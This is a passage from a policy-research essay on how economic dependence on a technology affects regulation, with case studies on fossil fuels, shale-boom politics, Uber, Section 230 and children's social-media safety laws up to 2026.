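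Nuclear power, the remaining case, already had a market when opposition grew. In the United States and France, the cost of building plants fell as the industry gained experience until about 1970, then rose. Korzekwa blames regulation and public opposition, while Hansen and Tickner put more weight on inflation, the cost of borrowing and weak demand for electricity. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. The industry's decline is therefore poor evidence that the political will to regulate was either strong or weak.

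Geoengineering and challenge trials fit the claim, but AI Impacts chose them because restraint had succeeded, and it is not clear that any company was losing much. A vaccine maker would have sold few extra doses by starting a month earlier, and nobody has offered to pay a firm to cool the planet. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show resistance to a strong temptation. The brief halt to leaded gasoline suggests that whether anyone expects to sell a technology may matter more than whether it is already selling.

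## Fossil fuels, 1965 to 2026

Coal, oil and natural gas supplied more than 90 per cent of the energy Americans used in 1965, when government scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson that burning them could change the climate. Almost nobody at the time could heat a home, travel to work or run a factory without fossil fuels, whereas drivers could later switch from leaded to unleaded gasoline. Congress has never passed a national limit on carbon dioxide, and most of the limits federal agencies wrote have not lasted.

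This record alone cannot show that economic dependence caused the delay, because for decades most uses of fossil fuels also had no good substitute. Better evidence comes from a drilling boom that began in 2003, which brought money to some American districts but not to their neighbours, largely because of differences in the rock beneath them. The districts that received the money elected more politicians who opposed environmental rules.

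### The 1965 warning and Exxon's forecasts

In November 1965 a panel of President Johnson's science advisers estimated that the air might contain about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide by 2000, enough to cause measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate. The only remedy the panel discussed was spreading reflective particles over the oceans; it did not suggest burning less fuel. Dependence on fossil fuels may have made a cut in their use hard to imagine, but the scientists also had no warming trend to cite.

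The evidence grew stronger over the next thirty years. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and in 1995 the United Nations' climate panel found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Scientific uncertainty is therefore a reasonable explanation for inaction in the 1970s, but a poor one for inaction after the mid-1990s.

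Some fossil fuel companies had good forecasts of global warming early on. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, recounts that the main American oil and gas trade association had known about the danger since at least the 1950s and the coal industry since at least the 1960s. The paper also compares Exxon's projections with later temperatures. According to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, the researchers started with more than 100 documents from 1977 to 2014, of which 12 contained usable projections. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections proved accurate, and on average they predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade.

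ExxonMobil publicly exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). Cigarette makers had done much the same with cancer research. In a conference summary of the same work, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) describe Exxon's projections as at least as skilful as those of academic and government models. The companies' campaign could make voters doubt the science, but officials still had forecasts of similar quality from their own scientists.

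### Carbon lock-in

Gregory Unruh, then a doctoral student at Tufts University, coined the term "carbon lock-in" in 1999 to explain why cleaner technologies spread slowly even when they appeared to save money. He argued that fossil fuel technology and the institutions around it had developed together, and that each now kept the other in place.

1. **Equipment.** A company builds a coal-fired power station and the lines to carry its output. Large plants make cheaper power, and every new customer spreads the cost of the network further, so the established system gets cheaper as it grows. A newcomer has no such advantage.
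2. **Firms.** Suppliers, banks and engineers specialise in the equipment that already exists. They improve it year by year, and they lend more readily to projects of a kind they know.
3. **Users.** Households buy appliances and move to places that make sense only with cheap energy. Suburbs built around the car are the clearest example.
4. **Public institutions.** Governments step in to make the service safe and available to everyone. They set prices that let utilities recover their investments, build roads, and create agencies whose job is to keep the system running. This makes the next power station a safe investment, and the process starts again.

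Unruh's account is a detailed version of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Both predict delay even if no company lobbies. Unruh's also includes parts of the state that earn nothing from fossil fuels, such as a regulator whose duty is to keep electricity cheap.

The theory of lock-in is better at explaining why a system has lasted than at predicting when it will change. Coal generated about half of American electricity in the mid-2000s and less than a fifth by 2023, even though its power stations, railways and mines were deeply entrenched. Cheap natural gas caused most of that fall. Gas plants could use the same power lines and customers didn't have to change anything, so lock-in protected the use of fossil fuels in general much better than it protected any one fuel.

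### The Senate vote of 1997

In July 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set limits for rich countries without setting them for developing countries over the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it.

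Coal and oil states alone could not have produced a unanimous vote. The result fits the idea that users of fossil fuels matter as well as producers, since every state depended on cheap energy. However, opposition to a treaty was weaker than the vote suggests. The resolution was not binding, and some senators who wanted a treaty, including John Kerry of Massachusetts, supported it as a demand that China and India take part. Competition from those countries was a real concern, but in 1988 the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol without a single vote against, even though that treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The likely cost of replacing fossil fuels made the same kind of exemption much harder to accept.

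### The cap-and-trade bill of 2009

Congress came closest to limiting carbon dioxide with the Waxman-Markey bill, written by two Democrats. It would have cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020, mainly through cap and trade, in which the government issues a fixed number of emission permits that companies can buy and sell. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but it died in the Senate in 2010.

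Companies spent more than $700 million on lobbying over the bill. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, puts this at about 14 per cent of all recorded lobbying at the time. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to estimate the effect of this lobbying. *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from Meng's research group, emLab, describes their method.

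Meng and Rode first needed to know which companies stood to lose. Companies' own statements might be misleading, so they used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the United States would adopt cap and trade. If a contract that pays $1 on adoption trades at 40 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 40 per cent. They compared these prices with share prices. If a company's shares tended to fall when the bill became more likely, investors expected the bill to hurt that company. Meng's earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, used the same approach to estimate that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion.

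Meng and Rode then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying. They interpreted the results with a model in which each company spends money to raise or lower the bill's chances, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The model implied that opponents' lobbying had more effect per dollar than supporters' lobbying. They estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chances from 55 to 42 per cent, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. They multiplied this 13-percentage-point drop by the $467 billion of climate damage that the law would have prevented worldwide, which gave an expected cost of about $60 billion.

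General Electric, which spent $53.7 million on lobbying, expected to gain from the bill, as did the oil company Chevron, which spent $18 million. Companies that expected to gain spent more overall than those that expected to lose. Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* reports that the biggest spender among the expected losers was the delivery company FedEx, with $35.8 million, followed by Boeing. Opposition to the bill therefore reached well beyond the companies that sell fossil fuels to those that burn a lot of them, as carbon lock-in would predict.

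The estimate of 13 points depends on several assumptions:

- Prediction market prices have to reflect the bill's true chances, and the share price movements have to be due to the bill and not to other news. The period included the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party movement and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost Democrats the sixty votes they needed to overcome a filibuster.
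- American disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but give only one total for the quarter, so any figure for a single bill is partly a guess.
- The data cover only companies listed on the stock market. These accounted for about 86 per cent of the spending, but campaign groups and private firms are missing.
- Meng and Rode did not observe lobbyists changing any senator's vote. They inferred how well lobbying worked from what companies with different stakes were willing to spend, which assumes that the companies spent sensibly.

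An earlier version of the study, summarised on Rode's website, put the effect at up to 12 points and the cost at $45 billion, so the estimate is at least fairly stable. Even if it is right, lobbying only partly explains the bill's failure, because the bill would have had little better than an even chance without it. Meng and Rode could not say why lobbying by those who expected to lose from the bill was more effective. One likely reason is that opponents needed only 41 Senate votes to block it, while supporters needed 60.

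They also found that giving more free permits to the companies with the most to lose would have reduced their reason to fight the bill and made it more likely to pass. But it would also have reduced public revenue and rewarded the companies that lobbied hardest.

### The shale boom as a natural experiment

It is usually hard to tell whether an industry changes local politics or settles where politicians already welcome it. The American shale boom comes close to an experiment because geology determined which places could gain. By the 1970s, geologists had mapped most of the country's shale, a dense rock that holds oil and gas, but nobody could extract much from it at a profit. Around 2003, companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing (fracking), which pumps water and chemicals into a well to crack the rock. Pennsylvania had six new shale wells in 2005 and 1,221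 in 2010.

Residents benefited directly, because American landowners often own the gas and oil under their land. In Louisiana's Haynesville shale, companies paid up to $30,000 an acre for signing a lease, plus a quarter of the value of the gas. An owner of one square mile could receive $19.2 million before drilling began. Fracking also brought noise, traffic and fears about drinking water, which could have made voters want stricter rules.

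In *Voter Preferences and Political Change*, Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan (2016) compared places with more and fewer shale wells in seven states from 1996 to 2012, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections. In House elections, a typical boom raised the Republican vote share by about 3 percentage points, or 4.5 points where a Democrat held the seat. It also made Democrats about 23 percentage points more likely to lose such a seat. They attribute 17 Republican gains in the House to the boom.

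The researchers also checked whether Republican areas had simply allowed more drilling. Boom areas showed no unusual swing to the Republicans before drilling started. They also predicted drilling from local geology and the total number of shale wells across the seven states, neither of which local politicians could control. The results were similar, although some were less statistically certain. One remaining worry is that shale areas are more rural than the rest, and rural America was moving towards the Republicans anyway. When the researchers looked only at areas that had a boom at some point, most of the results held, but the effect on elections for governor was no longer clear.

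In *The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict*, Cooper, Kim and Urpelainen (2018) made a narrower comparison, between congressional districts just inside the edge of the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation under Pennsylvania and nearby states, and neighbouring districts just outside it. For each of the 55 districts, they measured how often the representative voted for the environment, as judged by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group. Hardly anyone expected a gas boom there in 2003 and 2004, but by 2010 it was well under way.

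Representatives from shale districts cast 43 per cent of their votes for the environment before the boom and 33 per cent in 2010 and 2011. In the neighbouring districts, the figure rose from 38 to 43 per cent. The estimated effect of shale was therefore a drop of about 15 points, or 20 points if districts are compared only within the same state. Because there were so few districts, the 15-point estimate is compatible with a drop of anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The "after" period also contains only one general election, in 2010, which came too soon for voters to react to slow damage such as polluted groundwater.

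### Voters, donors or a change of party?

The boom changed Congress mostly by replacing Democrats with Republicans, and very few sitting members changed how they voted. Fedaseyeu and colleagues used ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores members of Congress from 0 to 100. After a boom, a district's average score fell by about 14 points. When they followed the same politician over time, the score fell by only about 2 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Cooper and colleagues likewise found a much smaller effect in districts that stayed with one party.

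Fedaseyeu and colleagues found that Democrats who moved to the right were no more likely to keep their seats, so they had little reason to move. The new Republicans also supported the rest of their party's programme. Ratings from civil liberties and trade union groups fell too, although drilling is unrelated to civil liberties. In a less polarised country, the same boom might have produced members who defended gas drilling but otherwise supported environmental rules.

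In exit polls, people who called themselves Democrats were more likely to vote Republican where there had been more drilling. *Voters and Donors* (Sances and You, 2022) compared individuals in postal districts with and without fracking. Turnout in presidential elections fell by one to two percentage points in fracking areas, and by as much as ten points among the most liberal voters (Sances and You, *How Fracking Increased Inequality in Political Participation*, The Journal of Politics Blog). In the seven states with the most fracking, donations to Republican candidates rose by about 20 per cent and donations to Democrats fell by about as much.

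The immediate cause was therefore a change of party. Voters and donors both contributed to it, but nobody has established how much each did. Findings on political competition also conflict. Sances and You suggest that turnout fell partly because elections became less competitive, while Fedaseyeu and colleagues found that more candidates stood after a boom.

These are the strongest results so far for the claim about early success, but they test only part of it. Climate scientists had been warning about fossil fuels for decades before the boom, so the main harm was already known when this commercial success came. The studies isolate the effect of new economic dependence on politics, which was large. They measure elections and votes in Congress, but they don't test whether any rule failed because of the boom.

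### State rules and local bans

In *The US Political Economy of Climate Change*, Zacher (2023) tested whether shale affected the rules states adopted. Federal law lets states choose between national emission standards for cars and California's stricter ones. Zacher found that states with shale under more than a tenth of their area were 26 percentage points less likely to adopt California's standards than the trend in other states would predict. The share of electricity that shale states required to come from renewable sources was also about 2 percentage points lower, though Zacher considers that result only suggestive.

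The timing weakens the result for cars. Connecticut and New Jersey adopted California's standards in 2004, and Arizona did so in 2006, but companies did not realise how much gas the Marcellus Shale held until 2008. Fracking cannot have caused differences that appeared before anyone expected it to matter. Part of the gap probably reflects other differences between the two groups of states, even though Zacher accounted for public opinion and party control.

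New York and Pennsylvania both lie over the Marcellus Shale. New York put fracking on hold before companies had built an industry there, and later banned it. Pennsylvania let drilling go ahead and became one of the country's largest gas producers. This fits the claim, since New York had few jobs or royalties to lose. But the ban may also reflect New York's more Democratic politics and concern about the reservoirs that supply New York City.

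By August 2015, 487 American municipalities had passed measures against fracking. Fedaseyeu and colleagues report that wherever opponents challenged a local ban, the state government won in court or passed a law overriding it, as happened in Denton, Texas. These local governments had the political will to restrict drilling, but states could overrule them.

### Coal counties and the politics of decline

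Cheap gas put coal miners out of work, and their communities moved towards the Republicans. In *Sources of Partisan Change*, Gazmararian (2023) compared coal-mining counties with similar neighbours in presidential elections from 1972 to 2020. After the shale boom began, the Republican share of the vote rose by 4.9 percentage points more in the coal counties than in their neighbours.

Gazmararian cites an estimate that cheaper gas explains 92 per cent of the fall in coal production. But in 60 interviews in south-western Pennsylvania, people blamed environmental regulation rather than gas. The shift to the Republicans was larger in counties farther from new gas power plants, where residents could not see what was replacing coal. Republican politicians and local newspapers also blamed regulation.

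This makes it harder to explain the other studies by prosperity alone. Places that gained from shale and places that lost from it both turned against the party that favored environmental rules, and some places in Pennsylvania and West Virginia had both gained and lost. Coal's decline is unlikely to explain much of what Cooper and colleagues found, since coal production in their main states was stable during the years they studied, but it could explain more of the later shift. An industry can weaken political will even when it isn't thriving. People may defend it more fiercely when they think a rule is about to destroy it.

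### Clean-energy subsidies and their defenders

If beneficiaries protect the source of their income, a government could make climate policy last by creating businesses and jobs that depend on it. Many supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 hoped it would work this way. The act offered tax credits, first estimated at around $370 billion over ten years, for wind and solar power, electric cars, batteries and the factories that make them. No Republican in Congress voted for it, but most of the new factory investment went to districts that Republicans represented.

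In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. In July only two House Republicans voted against the tax and spending law that cut many of them, so at least 19 of the signers voted for it. The law ended the credit for electric car buyers on 30 September 2025 and the one for home solar panels at the end of that year. New wind and solar farms had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify.

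The beneficiaries did save some of their subsidies. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage still run into the 2030s, as does much of the support for battery factories. A few Republican senators won wind and solar developers extra time to start building. Oil companies kept a credit for capturing carbon dioxide. Credits with support among Republicans or their traditional allies did best, while those for households were among the first to end.

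The shale studies help explain why the defence was weak. If sitting members seldom change their votes when the local economy changes, a new battery factory will not turn a Republican into a supporter of climate policy. Voters would have to elect someone else, but the subsidies had been in place for less than three years and many of the factories had not yet opened. A tax credit claimed by a company is also much less visible than a royalty cheque, which may matter if Gazmararian is right about how people assign credit and blame. And Republicans needed money for tax cuts, as New Zealand's government did when it repealed its tobacco law.

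The repeal therefore counts against the idea that jobs and investment automatically protect a policy. It is weaker evidence about established industries, because clean-energy firms had barely begun to build the ties with politicians, suppliers and unions that oil and gas companies had built over decades.

### Countries with stricter climate rules

Other rich countries also depended on fossil fuels, and some passed much stricter rules. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legally binding target for 2050 and required governments to meet a limit on emissions for each five-year period. Coal still produced about two-fifths of British electricity in 2012, but the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. By 2008 coal mining employed only a few thousand people, down from more than a million around 1920, and gas from the North Sea had already replaced much of the coal. Phasing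 out coal was easy partly because Britain's mining industry had collapsed for other reasons.

Sweden, which has almost no coal, oil or gas industry, has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991. The rate is now well over $100 a tonne, though manufacturers paid a lower rate for many years. Norway is a harder case for the claim because it is one of Europe's largest oil and gas producers, yet it has also taxed carbon since 1991, including emissions from its offshore platforms. But Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower and exports most of its oil and gas, so it can limit its own emissions without giving up the income from fuel that other countries burn.

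Germany had many more coal workers to consider. In 2020 it passed a law to end coal power by 2038 and promised about €40 billion to mining regions and more than €4 billion to the companies that ran its lignite plants. Australia, a major coal exporter, introduced a carbon price in July 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in April 2025 but kept the one on large industrial emitters. This suggests that millions of consumers who see a cost at the pump can be a bigger obstacle to carbon pricing than a few large companies.

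These cases fit the weak form of the claim fairly well. Strict rules came more easily where producers were few, sold their fuel abroad or received compensation. But these are a few well-known examples, and the countries also differ in their constitutions and party systems. Britain's governing party can usually pass a climate law with a simple majority, while in the US Senate 41 members can block one.

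### US greenhouse gas rules in 2026

After Congress failed to act, federal regulation depended on the Clean Air Act of 1970. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases were pollutants under that law. The EPA formally found in 2009 that they endangered public health, and in 2010 it issued the first national greenhouse gas limits for cars.

Power plants were harder to regulate. The EPA's 2015 plan would have shifted electricity generation away from coal, but the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court ruled that Congress had not clearly authorised such a plan. It applied the major questions doctrine, which had developed partly from the 2000 tobacco case, so the economic importance of fossil fuels became a legal argument against regulating them. By 2019 the power industry had already cut emissions about as much as the plan required by 2030,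 mainly because gas and renewable power had become cheap.

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 endangerment finding and with it all federal greenhouse gas limits on cars and trucks. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act had never given it the authority to set them. Environmental groups and states sued. In May 2025 Congress had voted to cancel California's permission to phase out sales of new gasoline cars, and in June the EPA had proposed repealing the limits on power plants. States can still act on their own, and California has extended its cap-and-trade scheme to 2045. But in November 2025 Pennsylvania's Democratic governor agreed to abandon plans to join a carbon market run by eastern states.

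A national limit on hydrofluorocarbons has had much wider support. These powerful greenhouse gases had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and in 2020 Congress ordered an 85 per cent cut in them. American chemical companies backed the law because they had substitutes to sell.

### Answers to the five questions

1. **Size at the first warning.** Fossil fuels already powered nearly the whole economy in 1965. Their early growth cannot have been a result of ignoring the warning, though much of their later growth was.
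2. **Time to a binding rule.** The first national limits on greenhouse gases from cars came 45 years after the warning to Johnson, and the EPA withdrew them 16 years later. Even counting from the mid-1990s, when the evidence was much firmer, the United States took about fifteen years to set a limit that did not last.
3. **Who resisted.** Coal and oil producers did, together with companies that burned a lot of fuel, mining communities and voters who feared higher prices. Some very large companies, including General Electric, expected to gain from a limit and lobbied too, but with less success.
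4. **Substitutes.** For most uses there was nothing comparable in price until the 2010s, when the cost of solar power fell by more than 80 per cent. This is the strongest rival explanation for the delay. It is less convincing for the 2020s, because Congress cut support for wind and solar power after they had become cheap.
5. **What broke the resistance.** In the United States a Supreme Court ruling did so for a time, but nothing has done so for good. Cheap gas reduced the use of coal more than any federal climate rule. Elsewhere it helped when the industry had already shrunk or when the government paid it to close.

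## Social media and ride-hailing, 1996 to 2026

In February 1996, eight years before Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook, Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Economic dependence can't explain that decision, because there was no social media industry yet. The dependence that developed later came more from users than from jobs. Social media companies and ride-hailing firms such as Uber have few employees for their size, but many of their customers use the apps daily and can vote against a politician who takes them away.

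Uber turned its customers against several city governments and often won. Social media companies benefited from inaction in Congress, which has passed no broad law on how websites and apps treat children since 1998. Free speech law and disputed evidence of harm also helped them. But governments restricted them in 2025 and 2026, when they were richer than ever. Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts, and almost every US state made Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accept limits on teenagers' use of its apps.

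### Section 230

Two court cases in New York prompted the 1996 law. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for a libel it had carried without checking, much as a bookshop is not responsible for every book it sells. In 1995 a state judge held a rival service, Prodigy, responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy removed some offensive messages. A company that removed offensive posts therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that left everything up.

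Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to reverse this, and the House of Representatives adopted it by 420 votes to 4. Their text, known as Section 230, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what someone else posts there, and protects sites that remove material in good faith. Congress said it wanted to keep the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Only about 40 million people worldwide were online that year.

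The Clinton administration announced in 1997 that the private sector should lead the growth of online commerce, and in 1998 Congress barred new taxes on internet access. This early policy was based on hopes of growth rather than existing jobs or revenue.

It is less clear how much of the later delay Section 230 caused. In 2000 the European Union chose weaker protection from liability, which a company loses if it knows about illegal material on its site and leaves it up. The same American companies still came to dominate Europe, and the EU did not pass its main law on platforms, the Digital Services Act, until 2022. Section 230 also had little to do with privacy, since it concerns what users post, not what companies collect about them.

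The main political effect of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post, may have been that it became hard to repeal. Companies built services around billions of posts that nobody checks in advance, and repeal would now affect every site with a comment section. Congress did narrow the shield in 2018, for sites that knowingly help sex traffickers. The Senate vote was 97 to 2, and Facebook supported the final bill.

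### How users become political allies

The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen call the influence companies gain through their customers "platform power". In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), they distinguish it from lobbying and from the threat to move jobs elsewhere. A company offers something cheap and convenient to millions of people, who build their routines around it. Politicians then hesitate to interfere because they expect customers to react angrily, and the company may not have to ask for anything.

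Uber could reach all its riders through their phones and give them a ready-made message to send, so it did the work of organising them. This partly contradicts Olson's argument that large groups organise badly.

In July 2012, the Washington, DC, city council considered a minimum fare for Uber's cars of five times the minimum taxi fare. Uber asked its customers to object, and by the company's count they sent 50,000 emails within a day. The council dropped the idea. Three years later, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "De Blasio" option to its app that showed riders long waits or no cars, and the city agreed to a study instead.

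Culpepper and Thelen think the alliance between companies and users is fragile because users are also citizens, and a scandal can make them think about privacy or democracy instead of convenience. Experimental evidence also suggests that people may use a product heavily without wanting to defend it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many apparently used TikTok because their friends did. Companies may not be able to count on such users to oppose a proposed rule that applies to everybody.

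### Where Uber won and where it lost

New York capped ride-hailing licences in August 2018, three years after the industry had defeated an earlier attempt. The city's fleet of hired cars had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000. Traffic was worse, and several drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. The industry's growth had created new opponents, including many drivers who supported a cap because they were competing for the same fares.

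In 2016, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum in Austin, Texas, to avoid fingerprint checks for drivers. They lost, with 56 per cent of voters against them, and left the city. A year later the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules and both companies came back. A company that loses a city vote can still win in the state legislature, where its opponents have less support. Texas had already overridden local bans on fracking.

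California's legislature passed a law in 2019 that would have made many drivers employees. Uber, Lyft and the delivery companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt themselves, and 59 per cent of voters approved it in November 2020. Uber did not make its first annual operating profit until 2023, so wide use and investors' money had been enough to give it political influence.

Uber did worse in much of Europe. In *Regulating Uber* (2018), Thelen compared the company's reception in the United States, Germany and Sweden. German taxi associations and public authorities united behind the existing licensing rules, and in 2015 a Frankfurt court banned Uber's service with unlicensed drivers nationwide. That service was about a year old in Germany and had few regular customers to defend it. In 2017 Uber left Denmark over a law that required taxi meters. London refused to renew its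 licence the same year, and more than 800,000 people signed a petition against the decision. Uber kept operating during its appeal and won a short licence in 2018 after changing how it handled safety complaints.

These cases give some support to the weak form of the claim, because Uber often defeated rules that came after it had won over a city's riders. But the German taxi trade was also better organised than the American one, and nobody has separated the effect of that from the effect of Uber's popularity with riders.

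TikTok tried the same tactic on Congress in March 2024. It urged its roughly 170 million American users to phone their representatives about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. So many people called that some offices switched off their phones. The committee responsible for the bill approved it the same day by 50 votes to 0, and it became law in April. But President Donald Trump did not have the political will to enforce it, and he declined to do so for a year, until a new group of investors took control of the American business in January 2026. The case is unusual because it involved national security, and fear of China can build support for few other technology rules.

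### Child safety in Congress

Congress passed its one broad law on children's data when the industry was tiny. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission reported that most children's websites collected personal details and that few of them involved parents. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, passed that October, requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13. Edward Markey, who sponsored the bill in the House, had wanted to cover children up to 16.

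The law applies to general-audience sites only when the company actually knows that a user is under 13, so companies had a reason not to find out. In 2026 a former engineer testified that Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

Two sets of disclosures later drew political attention to the industry. The first came in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Zuckerberg testified to Congress for two days, and members of both parties called for a privacy law, but Congress did not pass one. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, less than a month of its revenue.

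In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. In one presentation, the company's researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general had already urged Facebook to abandon a version of Instagram for younger children (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The company paused that project in September.

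Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps in their design to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use among minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House leaders never brought it to a vote, and it expired with that Congress.

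The House passed its own package in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called the revised House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). In August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the version with the duty of care (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Huamani and Ortutay (2026) wrote in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* that federal legislation had still only "meandered" by October.

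The 91 to 3 vote may not show strong political will, because senators risked little by voting for the bill if they expected the House to stop it. The dispute since then has been about the provision that would restrict companies most. Tobacco companies similarly accepted a mild warning label but fought rules on the product.

### Lobbying, free speech and disputed evidence

Facebook spent about $200,000 on federal lobbying in 2009 and more than $24 million in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, which compiles the disclosure forms. The 2024 total was a record for the company but only about 0.015 per cent of its revenue. Zuckerberg also lobbies in person. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows him in the Capitol that March after a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office.

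None of this proves that lobbying stopped the bill. The forms cover issues from taxes to immigration, and the industry was divided. Snap, X and Microsoft endorsed the bill, while trade groups for Meta and Google opposed it. In December 2024, as the bill was expiring, Meta announced a $10 billion data centre in Louisiana, the home state of the two most senior House Republicans. Such an investment could make a politician cautious, but House Republicans had raised objections about free speech months earlier.

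Those objections had a serious legal basis. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including speech that reaches children. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the parts of the 1996 law that restricted indecent material online, and courts kept a narrower 1998 law from ever taking effect. Civil liberties groups led both challenges. Large social media companies didn't exist yet, so their money can't explain the result.

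NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has since used this body of law to persuade judges to block child safety laws in several states. A lawsuit held up Florida's age limit for social media for years, according to Orlando Weekly, until a court let the state enforce it in 2025 while the case continued. Free speech law would have obstructed some of these rules even if the industry were small, but a small industry could not have paid for so many lawsuits.

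Other democracies, which don't have the First Amendment, were not much faster to regulate social media. Facebook reached a billion monthly users in 2012, but Britain didn't pass its Online Safety Act until 2023, and Australia didn't pass its age limit until 2024. American free speech law may therefore explain why Congress is a few years behind other legislatures, but not why nearly all of them waited at least a decade.

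Scientists also disagree about the harm from social media much more than they did about cigarettes by 1964. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. An average like that could hide serious harm to a minority, and a correlation can't show what causes what.

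A natural experiment gives firmer evidence of causation. Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared health surveys from colleges that already had it with those from colleges that did not yet. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, by about a fifth of the decline that studies find after people lose their jobs. However, early Facebook had no endless video feed, and college students are older than the children whom legislators now want to protect. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population.

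Companies were partly responsible for this uncertainty, because they held the best data. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) describes how they gave outside researchers access and later withdrew it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its public monitoring tool, in 2024. Belli writes from firsthand experience but also as an advocate, having founded Twitter's team on machine learning ethics and helped with the EU's rules on data access.

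Governments acted in 2024 and afterwards while scientists still disagreed, which suggests that uncertain evidence had not been the main obstacle to regulation. Uncertainty gave opponents a good argument, but by then it was no longer enough to stop a determined government.

### Age limits in Australia and elsewhere

Australia's parliament passed its age limit in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill, and the limit took effect in December 2025. Platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and X must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, even if their parents give permission. The companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but parents and children face no penalty.

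Australia's age limit for social media accounts was easier to adopt than most of the rules in earlier cases, for three reasons. The companies are foreign and employ few Australians. The people who lose their accounts are too young to vote, while their parents can, and a YouGov poll found 77 per cent of Australians in favour. Adults also keep their own accounts, just as Britain's generational tobacco ban spares existing adult users. Uber's riders, by contrast, were mostly adults who would have felt a restriction immediately.

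The first results of Australia's social media ban for under-16s are modest. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 per cent in December to 42.1 per cent in March, according to official figures in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. According to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), account numbers fell most clearly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

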